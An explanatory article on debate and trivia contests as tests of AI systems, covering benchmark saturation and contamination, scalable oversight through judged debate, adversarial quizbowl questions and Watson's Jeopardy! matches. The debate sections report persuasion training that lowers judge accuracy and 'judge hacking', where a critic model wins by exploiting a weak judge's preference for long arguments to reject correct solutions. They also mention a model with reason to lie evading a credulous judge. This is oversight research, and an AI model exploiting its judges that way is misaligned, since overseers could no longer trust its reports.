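# Debate and trivia contests as tests of AI systems

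## What debate and trivia contests are meant to measure

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually test their systems on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method, so anyone can test a new model on it and compare the result with those of older models. Contests are an alternative. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing positions, and a human or AI judge reads the exchange and names the winner or the correct answer. In a trivia match, human or machine players race to give answers the organisers already have. Some researchers also propose debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

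Much of the interest in contests comes from what has gone wrong with benchmarks.

### How benchmarks wear out

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of fifty research-level mathematics problems, most of them written by professors and postdocs. The best model scored about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the set saturated.

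A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computing exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the top five models' scores differ by no more than noise. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). Keeping the questions private didn't seem to prevent saturation, but that finding rests on only four private benchmarks.

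The figure of 29 also calls for some caution. Akhtar and colleagues calculate standard errors using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the analysis. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%, this gives 20 effective questions, a standard error of about 10 points for the gap, and an index of 0.86, well into the "high" band. Using all 400 questions reduces the standard error to 2.3 points and the index to about 0.05. The choice barely changes the ordering of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the finding that some are more saturated than others is reliable. But only 18% of them stay in the same one of the paper's five bands, so the claim that nearly half are saturated depends a good deal on which number is used.

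A benchmark can also fail through contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files, along with blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the questions. Similar questions get into the later stages of training, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard scores. Paraphrases and translations also count as contamination, so a search for exact matches will miss some cases.

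OpenAI found a serious problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that a model must fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or specific wording from the problem statement. Google's model did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

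Writing new and harder questions would help, but someone has to grade the answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* points out that even the best human experts know one narrow area, so they cannot grade work that spans several. Researching the answers online does not reliably help either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people who did this became more confident in an AI system's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

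### A debate and a tossup

Suppose two systems debate whether Rome or New York lies farther north, and a judge without a map has to choose between them. The system assigned to argue for New York says that New York gets snow most winters, while orange trees grow along the streets of Rome. The system arguing for Rome replies that ocean currents and winds keep western Europe mild for its latitude, and that Rome is just under 42 degrees north and New York just under 41. The first system objects that its opponent gave no source for these figures.

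Rome is correct, and a careful judge has a decent chance of seeing it, because the argument for Rome explained away the snow, while the latitudes went unanswered. A judge swayed by vivid details might still pick New York. Debate rewards finding the weak point in the other case and defending one's own under attack, so a system can know both latitudes and still lose.

A tossup is the basic question of quizbowl, a team trivia game that American students play. A moderator reads it aloud clue by clue, hardest clue first, and any player may interrupt to answer. For example, the moderator begins, "In 1906 this man and his brother stayed up in a balloon for more than 52 hours." An AI system buzzes and says Auguste Piccard. The guess is reasonable, because Piccard was also a balloonist with a brother, but it is wrong. The moderator continues for the other team, "He died on the Greenland ice in 1930."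 A human player buzzes and correctly answers Alfred Wegener before the moderator reads the last clue, that he proposed continental drift.

On a written test, everyone who has heard of Wegener would get the same mark. Here the buzzpoint, the place where a player interrupts, shows how few clues each player needs and how well they judge their own knowledge. The AI system in the example buzzed on too little evidence, which is a failure of calibration. A calibrated player's stated confidence matches how often they are right, so when they claim to be 75% sure, they are right three times in four.

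That failure also occurs in real systems. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026) describes a quizbowl system at the University of Maryland that answered 70% of a recent set of questions correctly, against about 55% for people. But in a 2025 study led by the same professor, the computer players overstated how likely they were to be right, which a plain accuracy score would not show. When the researchers weighted the results by how well players' confidence matched whether they were right, the humans scored higher.

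Both formats are older than today's chatbots. IBM's Watson won at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and computers have played quizbowl against people since 2015. The proposal to supervise AI through debate came in 2018, and IBM's Project Debater faced a human champion in 2019. Since then, the usual contestants have been language models.

### What a result can tell you

People use contest results to decide which system is stronger, whether the winning side was right, and whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system. These are separate questions, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

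A trivia contest can't separate a system's skill at winning from its correctness, because a system wins a tossup question by answering correctly. It also doesn't test how well people can supervise a system, because the moderator already has the answer.

A system wins a debate by convincing the judge. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) tested an AI debater against opening cases written by people, with Google's Gemini as judge, and the AI won 17 of 20 debates. The wins are some evidence of debating strength by Gemini's judging, but no evidence that the system's policies were the right ones, because policy questions have no answer key.

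Strength is still worth measuring, and debate can reveal problems that an accuracy score misses, such as contamination from test questions in the training data. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, trained a small Llama model on the test questions. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, but it did worse in debates about those questions, evidently because memorised answers gave it little to say when an opponent pushed back.

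To find out whether the winning side was right, the organisers need questions with known answers, and they have to keep those answers from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses two measures. Win rate is the share of debates a system wins, averaged over having it argue each side, because some answers are easier to defend. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer when two copies of the same system debate each other. Since the copies are equally skilled, judge accuracy reflects how much easier the truth is to defend than the falsehood.

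Supervision is the hardest of the three to test. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, a term that covers methods for a weaker supervisor to reliably assess a stronger AI system's work. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments that the reader doesn't know enough to check. The problem also affects training. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly, so if the raters make predictable mistakes, the model can learn to produce them.

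Researchers proposed debate as a solution because refuting a lie may be easier than spotting one unaided. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) write in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a model has an incentive to tell the truth if it knows that its opponent can catch a lie and refute it convincingly. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in the report once the opponent has pointed it out. Results so far are mixed on whether real judges can do even that.

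High judge accuracy alone doesn't show that a protocol provides oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. This judge would score very well on easy material, where current models mostly tell the truth. On a sample of school mathematics, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. But the judge would not be supervising the system at all, and would fail to catch a model that had a reason to lie.

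### Winning more while the judge gets worse

A system's win rate can rise while the judge's accuracy falls. For example, a system might debate 100 questions with two possible answers each, always against the same opponent, arguing for the right answer on 50 and the wrong answer on the other 50. Without any debate, the judge gets 65 of the 100 right. The developers then train the system to be more persuasive and run the debates again.

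| | Wins arguing the right answer (of 50) | Wins arguing the wrong answer (of 50) | Total wins | Questions the judge gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| After training | 48 | 37 | 85 | 61 |

Before training, the debates raised the number of answers the judge got right from 65 to 70. After training, the system wins 85% of its debates and looks much stronger, and in a sense it is, but the judge now gets fewer answers right than with no debate.

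Let a be the share of debates the system wins when it has the right answer, and b the share it wins when it has the wrong one. Its win rate is (a + b)/2. The judge is correct when the system wins with the right answer or loses with the wrong one, so the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2. Training that raises both a and b therefore raises the win rate, but it lowers the judge's accuracy if b rises more than a.

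Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues based their measure, the agent score difference, on that gap. It is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the system argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the system argues for that. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. With the win rates from the table in place of probabilities, the difference falls from 0.69 before training to 0.26 after it, which means the system still has an advantage when it argues for the true answer, but a much smaller one.

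Debaters' instructions often put winning first. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states that "winning the game is the primary objective" and forbids debaters to concede. That is reasonable if the opponent is good enough to expose a bad argument, and the whole proposal depends on that condition.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes early training runs in which debate failed. One model solved mathematics problems, and a critic argued to a weaker judge model that the solution was wrong. With no length limit, the critic's arguments grew longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. The solver initially solved more than half of these problems correctly, so the critic must have been persuading the judge to reject many correct solutions.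 This is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's errors rather than by being right. Word limits brought judge hacking under control, and training with debate then worked better than training without a critic.

### The other method with the same name

Most search results for "AI debate" are about "multi-agent debate", in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds, before a majority vote settles the result. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) uses a typical prompt, which contains the other agents' solutions and a request for an updated answer. The aim is a better joint answer. Unlike in a debate contest, the models have no sides to defend and no judge picks a winner.

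The case for the method is weaker than its popularity suggests. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the discussion from the voting on seven benchmarks and found that majority voting alone accounts for most of the gains. They explain this with a mathematical model in which the agents' beliefs form a martingale, a quantity whose expected value after the next step equals its current value. Discussion changes individual models' answers, but on average it doesn't move them towards the correct one. It can also lower accuracy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that it did so in every case on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Newer versions of the method make the vote part of the discussion. In *Hear Both Sides* (2026), each model is given the previous round's majority answer before it responds.

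None of this is evidence for or against debate before a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes the same distinction between the two methods. From here on, "debate" means only the judged kind.

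## Writing trivia questions that separate strong systems from weak ones

Organisers can't tell which system is stronger from a question that every system gets right or every system gets wrong. They can use item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, to work out how much they can learn from each question.

### What makes a question informative

A common form of the theory gives a player's chance of answering a question correctly as

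P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(s − b)))

where s is the player's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with skill. A player whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. A computer fits them all together to a record of which players answered which questions correctly. The scale is arbitrary, so a skill of 0 is only a convenient reference point.

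Suppose two systems have skills of 0 and 1, and the organisers are considering three questions.

| Question | a | b | Weaker system's chance | Stronger system's chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well pitched | 2 | 0.5 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 points |
| Too easy | 2 | −2 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |
| Ambiguous | 0.2 | 0.5 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5.0 points |

Statisticians measure a question's value by its information, a²P(1 − P). For a player halfway between the two systems, the well-pitched question has an information of 1, the easy one 0.027 and the ambiguous one 0.01. Information adds up across questions, so the organisers would need about 38 easy questions, or 100 ambiguous ones, to learn as much as from one well-pitched one.

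The share of players who answer a question correctly doesn't show whether it separates strong players from weak ones. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) compares "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi, with "Who founded Tbilisi?" Half the players might miss each question, but mostly weaker players miss the one about the founder, while strong and weak players alike miss the ambiguous one, which gives it a low discrimination value (a). If a question is so flawed that almost nobody answers it correctly, the fitted model may treat it as very hard, so an editor still has to read it.

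Fitting the model also takes a lot of players, because five AI systems give only five right-or-wrong marks per question. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé III and colleagues, 2024) used over 300,000 responses from 155 quizbowl players and about 70 AI systems. Its model, CAIMIRA, gives each player five skill scores instead of one, since a player can be good at history and bad at science. Each question gets five difficulties and five weights for how much each skill matters to it. CAIMIRA predicts these from the question's text, so it can rate a question that nobody has answered yet.

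People did better on questions that hinted at a story or character without naming anything. Large models such as GPT-4 Turbo did better when the clues named events and places, as in a question about a man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are long out of date, and some may have trained on the questions, which had been public since 2011. Only five people had answered more than 1,500 questions each, so the researchers pooled players into groups. They also assumed that anyone who was right after one clue would have been right after every later clue.

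### Why the order of clues matters

*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) includes a typical tossup whose answer is *Madama Butterfly*. It begins with the aria "Un bel dì", in which the heroine imagines the day her lover's ship will arrive. It then mentions two lesser characters, the consul Sharpless and the maid Suzuki. The third sentence describes the ending, in which the heroine blindfolds her child and stabs herself after Pinkerton returns with a wife. The last sentence asks for the Puccini opera about an American lieutenant's affair with a Japanese woman, Cio-Cio-San.

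An opera lover might buzz at the aria, someone who saw the opera once might need the clue about the ending, and many people with a decent general education would know the answer by the last sentence. If the sentence about Puccini came first, all three would know the answer then, and whoever buzzed fastest would win.

In terms of the formula, a tossup is several questions in one. Suppose the first sentence alone has a difficulty of 2, the first two together 1, the first three 0, and the whole question −1. The system with a skill of 1 then has a 50% chance of answering correctly after two sentences, and the system with a skill of 0 after three. If the easiest clue came first, the difficulty would be −1 or lower from the start, and with a at 2, both systems would have at least an 88% chance after one sentence. *How to Write Questions*, from Quizbowl at the University of Washington, therefore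 advises writers to plot the difficulty of each clue and aim for a staircase.

A one-line trivia question has a single step. An essay on the blog of the Los Angeles Review of Books contrasts "Name the leader of Tibetan Buddhism" with a longer version that starts with the name Tenzin Gyatso and his exile from Lhasa. Players who know more about the Dalai Lama can interrupt the longer version early, while the short one mostly rewards reflexes. Still, most factual benchmarks use one-line questions because they are quick to write and a program can grade thousands of them.

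Clues that run from hard to easy for people may not do so for machines. Wallace and colleagues point out that even a simple program solves the *Butterfly* question from the name of the aria, because a computer can store every aria in every opera. Similarly, the word "martensite" comes up only in quizbowl questions about steel, so a program needs just one rule to answer any question that mentions it. Writers who want an informative buzzpoint from an AI system have to check which clues are hard for such systems, and that changes from year to year.

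### How trivia sets age

*Jeopardy!* has the longest record. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on an archive of 529,939 clues from 1984 to 2025. The model is a 9-gigabyte file, and the run took under five hours on one workstation graphics card. It had to answer every clue and got 67.0% right. IBM's Watson, which ran on ninety servers, got 75.4% when scored on every clue from its 2011 contest. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, scored 96% on a random sample of 300 clues from the archive, which suggests that the archive is close to saturated.

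Jeopardy's own difficulty levels had little effect on the small model, which got 71% of the low-value clues right and 64% of the high-value ones. The type of clue mattered more. The model scored 88% on science, 87% on places and 58% on wordplay. On Final Jeopardy clues, which usually require lateral thinking, it scored 48%. An organiser who picked questions by dollar value would therefore get a poor spread of difficulty for machines.

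Since the clues are all over the web, the model may have trained on many of them. To check for this, Noever and McKee tested it on 8,950 clues that aired from 2025 onwards, after its training data ended. It got 65% right, two points lower than on the whole archive. A model that was mostly reciting old clues would have done much worse, so contamination seems to explain little of the score. The drop is probably real, because the sampling error on the 65% is only about half a point. But part of it may come from differences between seasons, since the model also did slightly better on the earliest years than on later ones. A comparison with the seasons just before the cutoff would have been cleaner.

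Quiz writers return to the same presidents and rivers, so a model may have seen dozens of earlier clues with the same answer as a new one. Testing with new clues still shows that the model isn't relying on having seen the exact clue. That is most of what matters in a trivia contest, since human players also study old questions.

The comparison is much less informative about Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 95% on 300 of the newer clues. With samples this small, the one-point gap has a margin of error of more than three points. Noever and McKee also used the cutoff date for Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, so a model as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 may well have trained on clues from 2025. To run this check, contest organisers need questions that are unpublished or newer than every system they test.

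More recent tests rely on obscure facts. OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, after models had saturated older sets such as TriviaQA. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut its 4,326 questions to 1,000, partly by removing near-duplicates and questions with wrong or disputed answers. One that remains asks for the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. In September 2025 the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100. That December Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy of 54.5% for that model and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That result is now a year old, and the best models today probably do better. Models have to answer from memory, because even the 2025 models scored almost perfectly when they could search the web.

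These scores also depend on how willing a model is to guess. SimpleQA Verified combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions a model attempts. In the original tests, GPT-5 attempted 95% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 36%. Both got about 54% of their attempted questions right, but GPT-5 scored 52.3 and Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3. In the runs for Epoch AI's SimpleQA Verified leaderboard, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI started telling models not to abstain and retired its earlier scores, so the old and new scores aren't comparable.

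### Writing questions against a model

Because ordinary questions become outdated quickly, some organisers ask writers for adversarial questions, which are designed to defeat current AI systems but remain fair and answerable for people. Wallace and colleagues built an interface for writing these questions. As the writer types, it lists the model's top five guesses, marks where the model first gets the answer right, and highlights the words that most affected its guess.

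In one example, an author writes a question about Johannes Brahms. The first draft says that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer the music behind his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*, and the model gets the answer almost immediately. The author notices that Pohl's name is on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so the next draft calls him "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein" and adds that Ignaz Pleyel may have written the theme. The model guesses Chopin. When the author restores the title of the piece, the model answers correctly again, so the author gives the title in German. Every clue still points to Brahms, and a listener who knows the music should have little trouble answering.

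In this way, 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions. In a sample of 100, the most common trick was to paraphrase a familiar clue (38%). Other questions used clues the models hadn't seen before (26%) or needed several steps of reasoning (25%). For example, one question required naming the man honoured by the building where the "I Have a Dream" speech was given. The model's answer was Martin Luther King Jr., but the correct answer is Abraham Lincoln.

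The next step is to check that people can still answer the questions. Wallace and colleagues read 60 of the adversarial questions and 60 ordinary ones to experienced players. The players got 90% of the adversarial questions right and 84% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be chance, and they buzzed earlier on the adversarial ones. A neural model of the time, which the question writers had never targeted, fell from 54% on ordinary questions to 32% on those aimed at a search-based system.

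That advantage didn't last. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 80% of the *Trick Me* questions correctly after only 60% of the clues, according to *GRACE*, a quizbowl dataset for testing calibration (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025).

Editing can also remove a large share of the questions. For a newer set called AdvQA, trivia writers produced 399 questions in a spring 2023 competition. An expert editor reviewed them, and then eight teams of trivia experts played them and flagged the bad ones, which left 182.

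Sung, Gor and colleagues, who made AdvQA, also devised AdvScore, a measure of whether a question defeats models but not people. They fit the item response model to both groups, then take the average skill of the above-average people and of the above-average models. The margin, μ, is the first group's chance of answering correctly minus the second's. The full score for a question is

AdvScore = μ/(1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

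where δ measures disagreement among the best human players and κ, which runs from 0 to 1, rises with the question's discrimination. A positive score means that the question favours people. For AdvQA the averages are μ = 0.17, δ = 0.08 and κ = 0.93, which gives a score of about 0.3.

The δ term doesn't really penalise ambiguity, though it is meant to. The researchers calculate it from the probabilities in the fitted model, which gives every expert nearly the same probability when a question's discrimination is close to zero. An ambiguous question can therefore have almost no measured disagreement. It still gets a low score because the margin, μ, also shrinks towards zero when discrimination is low.

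AdvScore is more useful for tracking how a set ages, since anyone can recalculate it with newer models. The *Trick Me* questions had the highest score of four datasets against the models of 2020, but their score had dropped to 0.13 by 2024. It remained positive even though GPT-4 does well on the questions, because AdvScore averages over a group of models that includes weaker ones. Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions such as the capital of the second-largest US state, has favoured models over people since 2022 and stood at −0.21. AdvQA had the highest score in 2024 and the smallest decline. However, the same team designed both AdvQA and AdvScore, and the AdvQA questions dated only from 2023, so they had had less time to leak into training data.

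### Image questions and author payments in 2026

Some organisers now add images to make questions harder for AI systems. QANTA, a quizbowl competition for people and AI systems with roots at the University of Maryland, moved to tossups that mix text and images for its June 2026 tournaments. An image can be a photograph, artwork, map or scientific figure. Under QANTA's rules for writers, it must add information that isn't in the text, and experts should recognise it, but it shouldn't give the answer away at once. Questions must be original, and writers may not communicate with the teams building computer systems. Writers can test AI systems on a question in the submission interface as they revise it.

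Famous images are a poor choice because models have probably seen them in training. QANTA's *What's a Pyramidal Adversarial Question* suggests that writers crop, redraw or annotate them. It also says that nobody should be able to solve the question from the text or the image alone. Writers can't fully satisfy both this rule and the competition's other rules, which say that the text before an image should be enough for a skilled player to buzz. A system that ignores images could do well on questions with enough information in the text.

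Question writers receive $5 for each accepted question. QANTA's *Prizes and Awards* also lists separate prizes for quality and adversarialness, with $50 for the best question and $100 for the best packet (a set of questions) in each category. Separate prizes make sense because a writer paid only for defeating machines can do it with a bad question.

A good adversarial question can produce a clear difference between people and AI systems. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a question that combined text with images from René Magritte's paintings. People often worked out midway through the question that the answer was "apple", while several AI systems settled on wrong answers such as "skull".

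### How a question set goes wrong

Ambiguity is the most basic fault in a trivia question. When Sung, Gor and colleagues tried using crowdworkers, they got questions such as "Who led the final siege of Constantinople?", where the answer depends on which siege counts as final. QANTA's guide warns against similar problems, including "Where is X?" when either a city or a country would be a correct answer, false assumptions, and words like "greatest" without a stated criterion. Ambiguous questions have low discrimination in the results, and during a test match, experts will give different answers to them and be able to defend those answers.

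Some questions are hard only for older models. Carroll mentions that students at Maryland can beat an AI system by asking about facts too recent for its training data, such as the title of a book that came out last week. A model trained a few months later may answer easily, so the question measures the age of the training data more than the system's ability. Organisers can catch such questions by running the whole set on each new model. If the gap between people and machines closes, the questions are no longer adversarial.

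A question set can also be unfair to the system its writers targeted. In a second round of writing, Wallace and colleagues had writers target either a search-based system or a neural one. Questions written against the search-based system also lowered the neural models' accuracy, but those written against the neural system barely affected the search-based one. A ranking based on questions written against the neural system would overrate the search-based system.

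SimpleQA Verified may have a mild version of this problem. Haas and colleagues favoured keeping questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, and two newer Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same or slightly higher. Such a filter should lower GPT-4o's score, but the researchers also changed the mix of topics, so the filter may not explain all of these differences. A sign of this problem is that the target system and related models score much lower on the filtered questions than on unfiltered ones.

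It is safer to filter questions with models that won't be in the contest. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set of 2,104 factual questions selected because they were challenging for a group of open-source models. Half of the questions are private, which helps against contamination. Filtering with open-source models should be fairer to the closed commercial models, but any model from the filtering group would start at a disadvantage.

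Narrow coverage can also distort a ranking. The original SimpleQA had 119 questions about when different Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of all its questions asked for a date, so a model that was bad at dates would look worse at facts in general. QANTA's 2023 guide, *How to Write Good Questions*, says existing questions are "mostly about American men" and gives writers higher scores for including people from underrepresented groups. To check for narrow coverage, organisers can leave out one subject at a time and recalculate the ranking. If a system loses its lead when, say, the American history questions are left out, the lead depended on that subject. Language coverage is harder to check. Gor and colleagues had only English questions and knew of no multilingual trivia set with records of human players, so their findings about people and machines may not hold in other languages.

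## Running and scoring a trivia match

Even good questions can give a misleading result if the two sides play under different conditions. A program can receive a clue as text instantly and press a buzzer within milliseconds, while a person has to listen, think and move a thumb. Organisers can't remove every difference, so they have to decide which ones are part of the skill they want to measure.

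### Fair conditions for people and machines

A text-based language model doesn't listen to a moderator and interrupt, so organisers often work out its answers in advance. For the 2024 QANTA matches, Sung and colleagues gave each model the first clue of a tossup, then the first two, and so on, and recorded its guess and confidence each time. In the live match, the moderator read the question aloud and stopped where the model's confidence had first passed a set level. This is fair in that the model never answers from a clue its opponents haven't heard. But the method ignores thinking time, so a model that needs a minute per clue plays as fast as one that needs a tenth of a second. The point where a model buzzes is also fixed beforehand, so it can't change with the score or with another team's wrong answer.

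A wrong answer can help the next player. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a clue about a New Jersey university. Once the host has rejected Princeton, the next player can be fairly sure the answer is Rutgers. Under QANTA's *Human Rules* for 2026, people hear the other team's wrong answers, while computer players learn only that an answer was wrong, which puts the computers at a slight disadvantage.

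According to QANTA's *Rules Overview*, human players see an image while the moderator is still reading the accompanying text, but computers receive it only after the moderator has finished, so that people have time to react.

Access to a search engine would turn a test of knowledge into a test of looking things up. QANTA's *Computer Rules* bans calls to outside services during evaluation. It also handicaps systems by size. The organisers multiply a system's points by 1 − S/C, where S is the system's size and C is the size limit for its class. In the 6 GB class, a 1 GB system keeps five-sixths of its points and a 3 GB system keeps half, so a 1 GB system with 60 points beats a 3 GB system with 90, by 50 to 45. A system that uses the full 6 GB scores zero however well it plays.

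Someone also has to decide which answers count as correct. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) describes a *Jeopardy!* clue whose recorded answer is Mark Twain, so a program that compares strings would mark "Samuel Clemens" wrong. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger also looked at 100 questions on which one reading-comprehension system had beaten another, and judged about two-thirds of the wins spurious. In most of those cases, the two systems gave essentially the same answer.

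Trivia organisers judge answers using lists of acceptable variants and, if a team protests, a ruling from someone who knows the subject. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) describes a match between computers and trivia experts in which a human judge researched every answer. Quizbowl moderators also prompt players whose answer is too general, such as "energy" for "potential energy". The 2026 rules guarantee prompts to people but let the tournament director decide whether computers get them. Without prompts, a computer would lose some questions that a person with the same knowledge would win.

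The choice of human opponents matters too. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger repeat a workshop participant's remark that a system can be better than the average human at brain surgery without being superhuman at it. Likewise, beating distracted crowdworkers at trivia does not make a system superhuman at trivia.

### Watson and the buzzer

In February 2011, IBM's Watson played two televised games of *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the two best players in the show's history. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. People still argue about how much of that margin came from its advantage on the buzzer.

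On *Jeopardy!*, players must wait until the host finishes reading the clue before they buzz. The first to buzz after that gets to answer, and anyone who buzzes too early is locked out for a fraction of a second. Strong players have often all worked out the answer by the end of the clue, so timing decides who gets the money. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger call the show's buzzers "a gimmick to ensure good television" and cite an interview in which Jennings explains how much depends on not buzzing too soon. A computer that responds to an electronic signal doesn't get nervous and buzz early.

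IBM's engineers replied at the time that Watson had to press a physical button like everyone else. They also pointed out that Watson could only react to the signal, while the best human players anticipate the signal and can sometimes press sooner than any reaction would allow.

Judging by IBM's own figures, this reply seems only partly right. Tesauro and colleagues, who built Watson's game strategy, estimated how often Watson won the buzzer when opponents were also trying to buzz in. It won about 80% of the time against two average contestants, 73% against champions and 70% against "grand champions", a model of the ten best players that IBM used to prepare for Jennings and Rutter. Three equally quick players would each win a third of the time. So people did beat Watson to the buzzer, but much less often than they would have in an even contest.

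Suppose Watson and the two human players all know the answers to the same 40 clues. If Watson wins the buzzer on 70% of them, it answers 28 and each person answers six. The final scores would make Watson look far more knowledgeable, even though all three players knew the same answers.

Watson needed more than a fast buzzer, because a player who buzzes in and answers wrong loses money. It had to find answers to difficult clues in a few seconds and judge which ones to trust. It also had an advantage in strategy, which is an impressive skill but, like buzzer speed, is not knowledge. Tesauro and colleagues tuned its wagers over millions of simulated games, and it calculated the chance that each square hid a Daily Double, a clue on which a player can bet a large sum.

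Watson's practice games are better evidence of its strength than the two televised ones. It played more than 100, and in the last 55 it faced former contestants who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions. It won 71% of those 55, with a standard error of six percentage points. Watson had its buzzer advantage in the practice games too, so the extra games give a more precise measure of the same mixture of skills. An organiser who wanted to measure knowledge could let everyone who presses within half a second of the signal write down an answer.

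Reaction speed matters less in quizbowl because players can interrupt the question at any word. A player who recognises a clue two sentences before an opponent does wins by several seconds, so a tenth of a second at the buzzer makes no difference. Reaction speed still matters when both players recognise the same clue.

### The quizbowl matches

QANTA was originally a quizbowl system built by researchers in Maryland and Colorado, and the competition later took the same name. Each of the best-known matches between people and computers was a single game.

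| Year | Human side | Result | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Team at a national high school championship | 200–200 tie | 1 |
| 2015 | Ken Jennings | Computer won | 1 |
| 2016 | Strong team at the same championship | People won | 1 |
| 2017 | Volunteer team at the same championship | Computer won 260–215 | 1 |
| 2017 | Six quiz experts | Computer won | 1 |
| 2019 | Four *Jeopardy!* champions | People won 190–160 | 1 |
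| 2024 | Human quizbowl teams | GPT-4o won 14 | 18 |
| 2024 | Human quizbowl teams | GPT-4 won 9 | 18 |
| 2024 | Human quizbowl teams | Mistral-7b-Instruct won 3 | 20 |

Accounts of the 2015 tie differ on who the computer's opponents were. University of Colorado Boulder's *Professor's Quiz Bowl robot goes head-to-head with humans* describes four *Jeopardy!* champions, who were losing 65–0 after five tossups but recovered. One of them compared the computer to "a very good eighth-grader". *Quizbowl* (2019) describes a team of tournament organisers. Both accounts may be true, since many quizbowl organisers are excellent players.

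The computer lost in 2016 partly because of a software failure. In UMIACS's *UMD Computerized System Beats Human Quiz Bowl Team at Atlanta Exhibition* (2017), project leader Jordan Boyd-Graber explains that the part of the system that generated guesses wasn't properly connected to the part that decided when to buzz. The researchers fixed this, and the computer won the following year. *Studio Ousia's Quiz Bowl Question Answering System* (Yamada, Tamaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that later in 2017 a different system, from the Japanese company Studio Ousia, beat six leading quiz players "by a wide margin".

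The human win in 2019 probably wasn't the reversal it appears to be. QANTA's *Competitions* notes that undergraduates built the 2019 system and that it was "not as high-powered" as the others. Roger Craig, one of the four champions, told Carroll that his team would have won perhaps 60% of repeated matches. The score supports that modest estimate, since at ten points a tossup, two questions going the other way would have changed the winner. Three would have done so in 2017, when the computer won.

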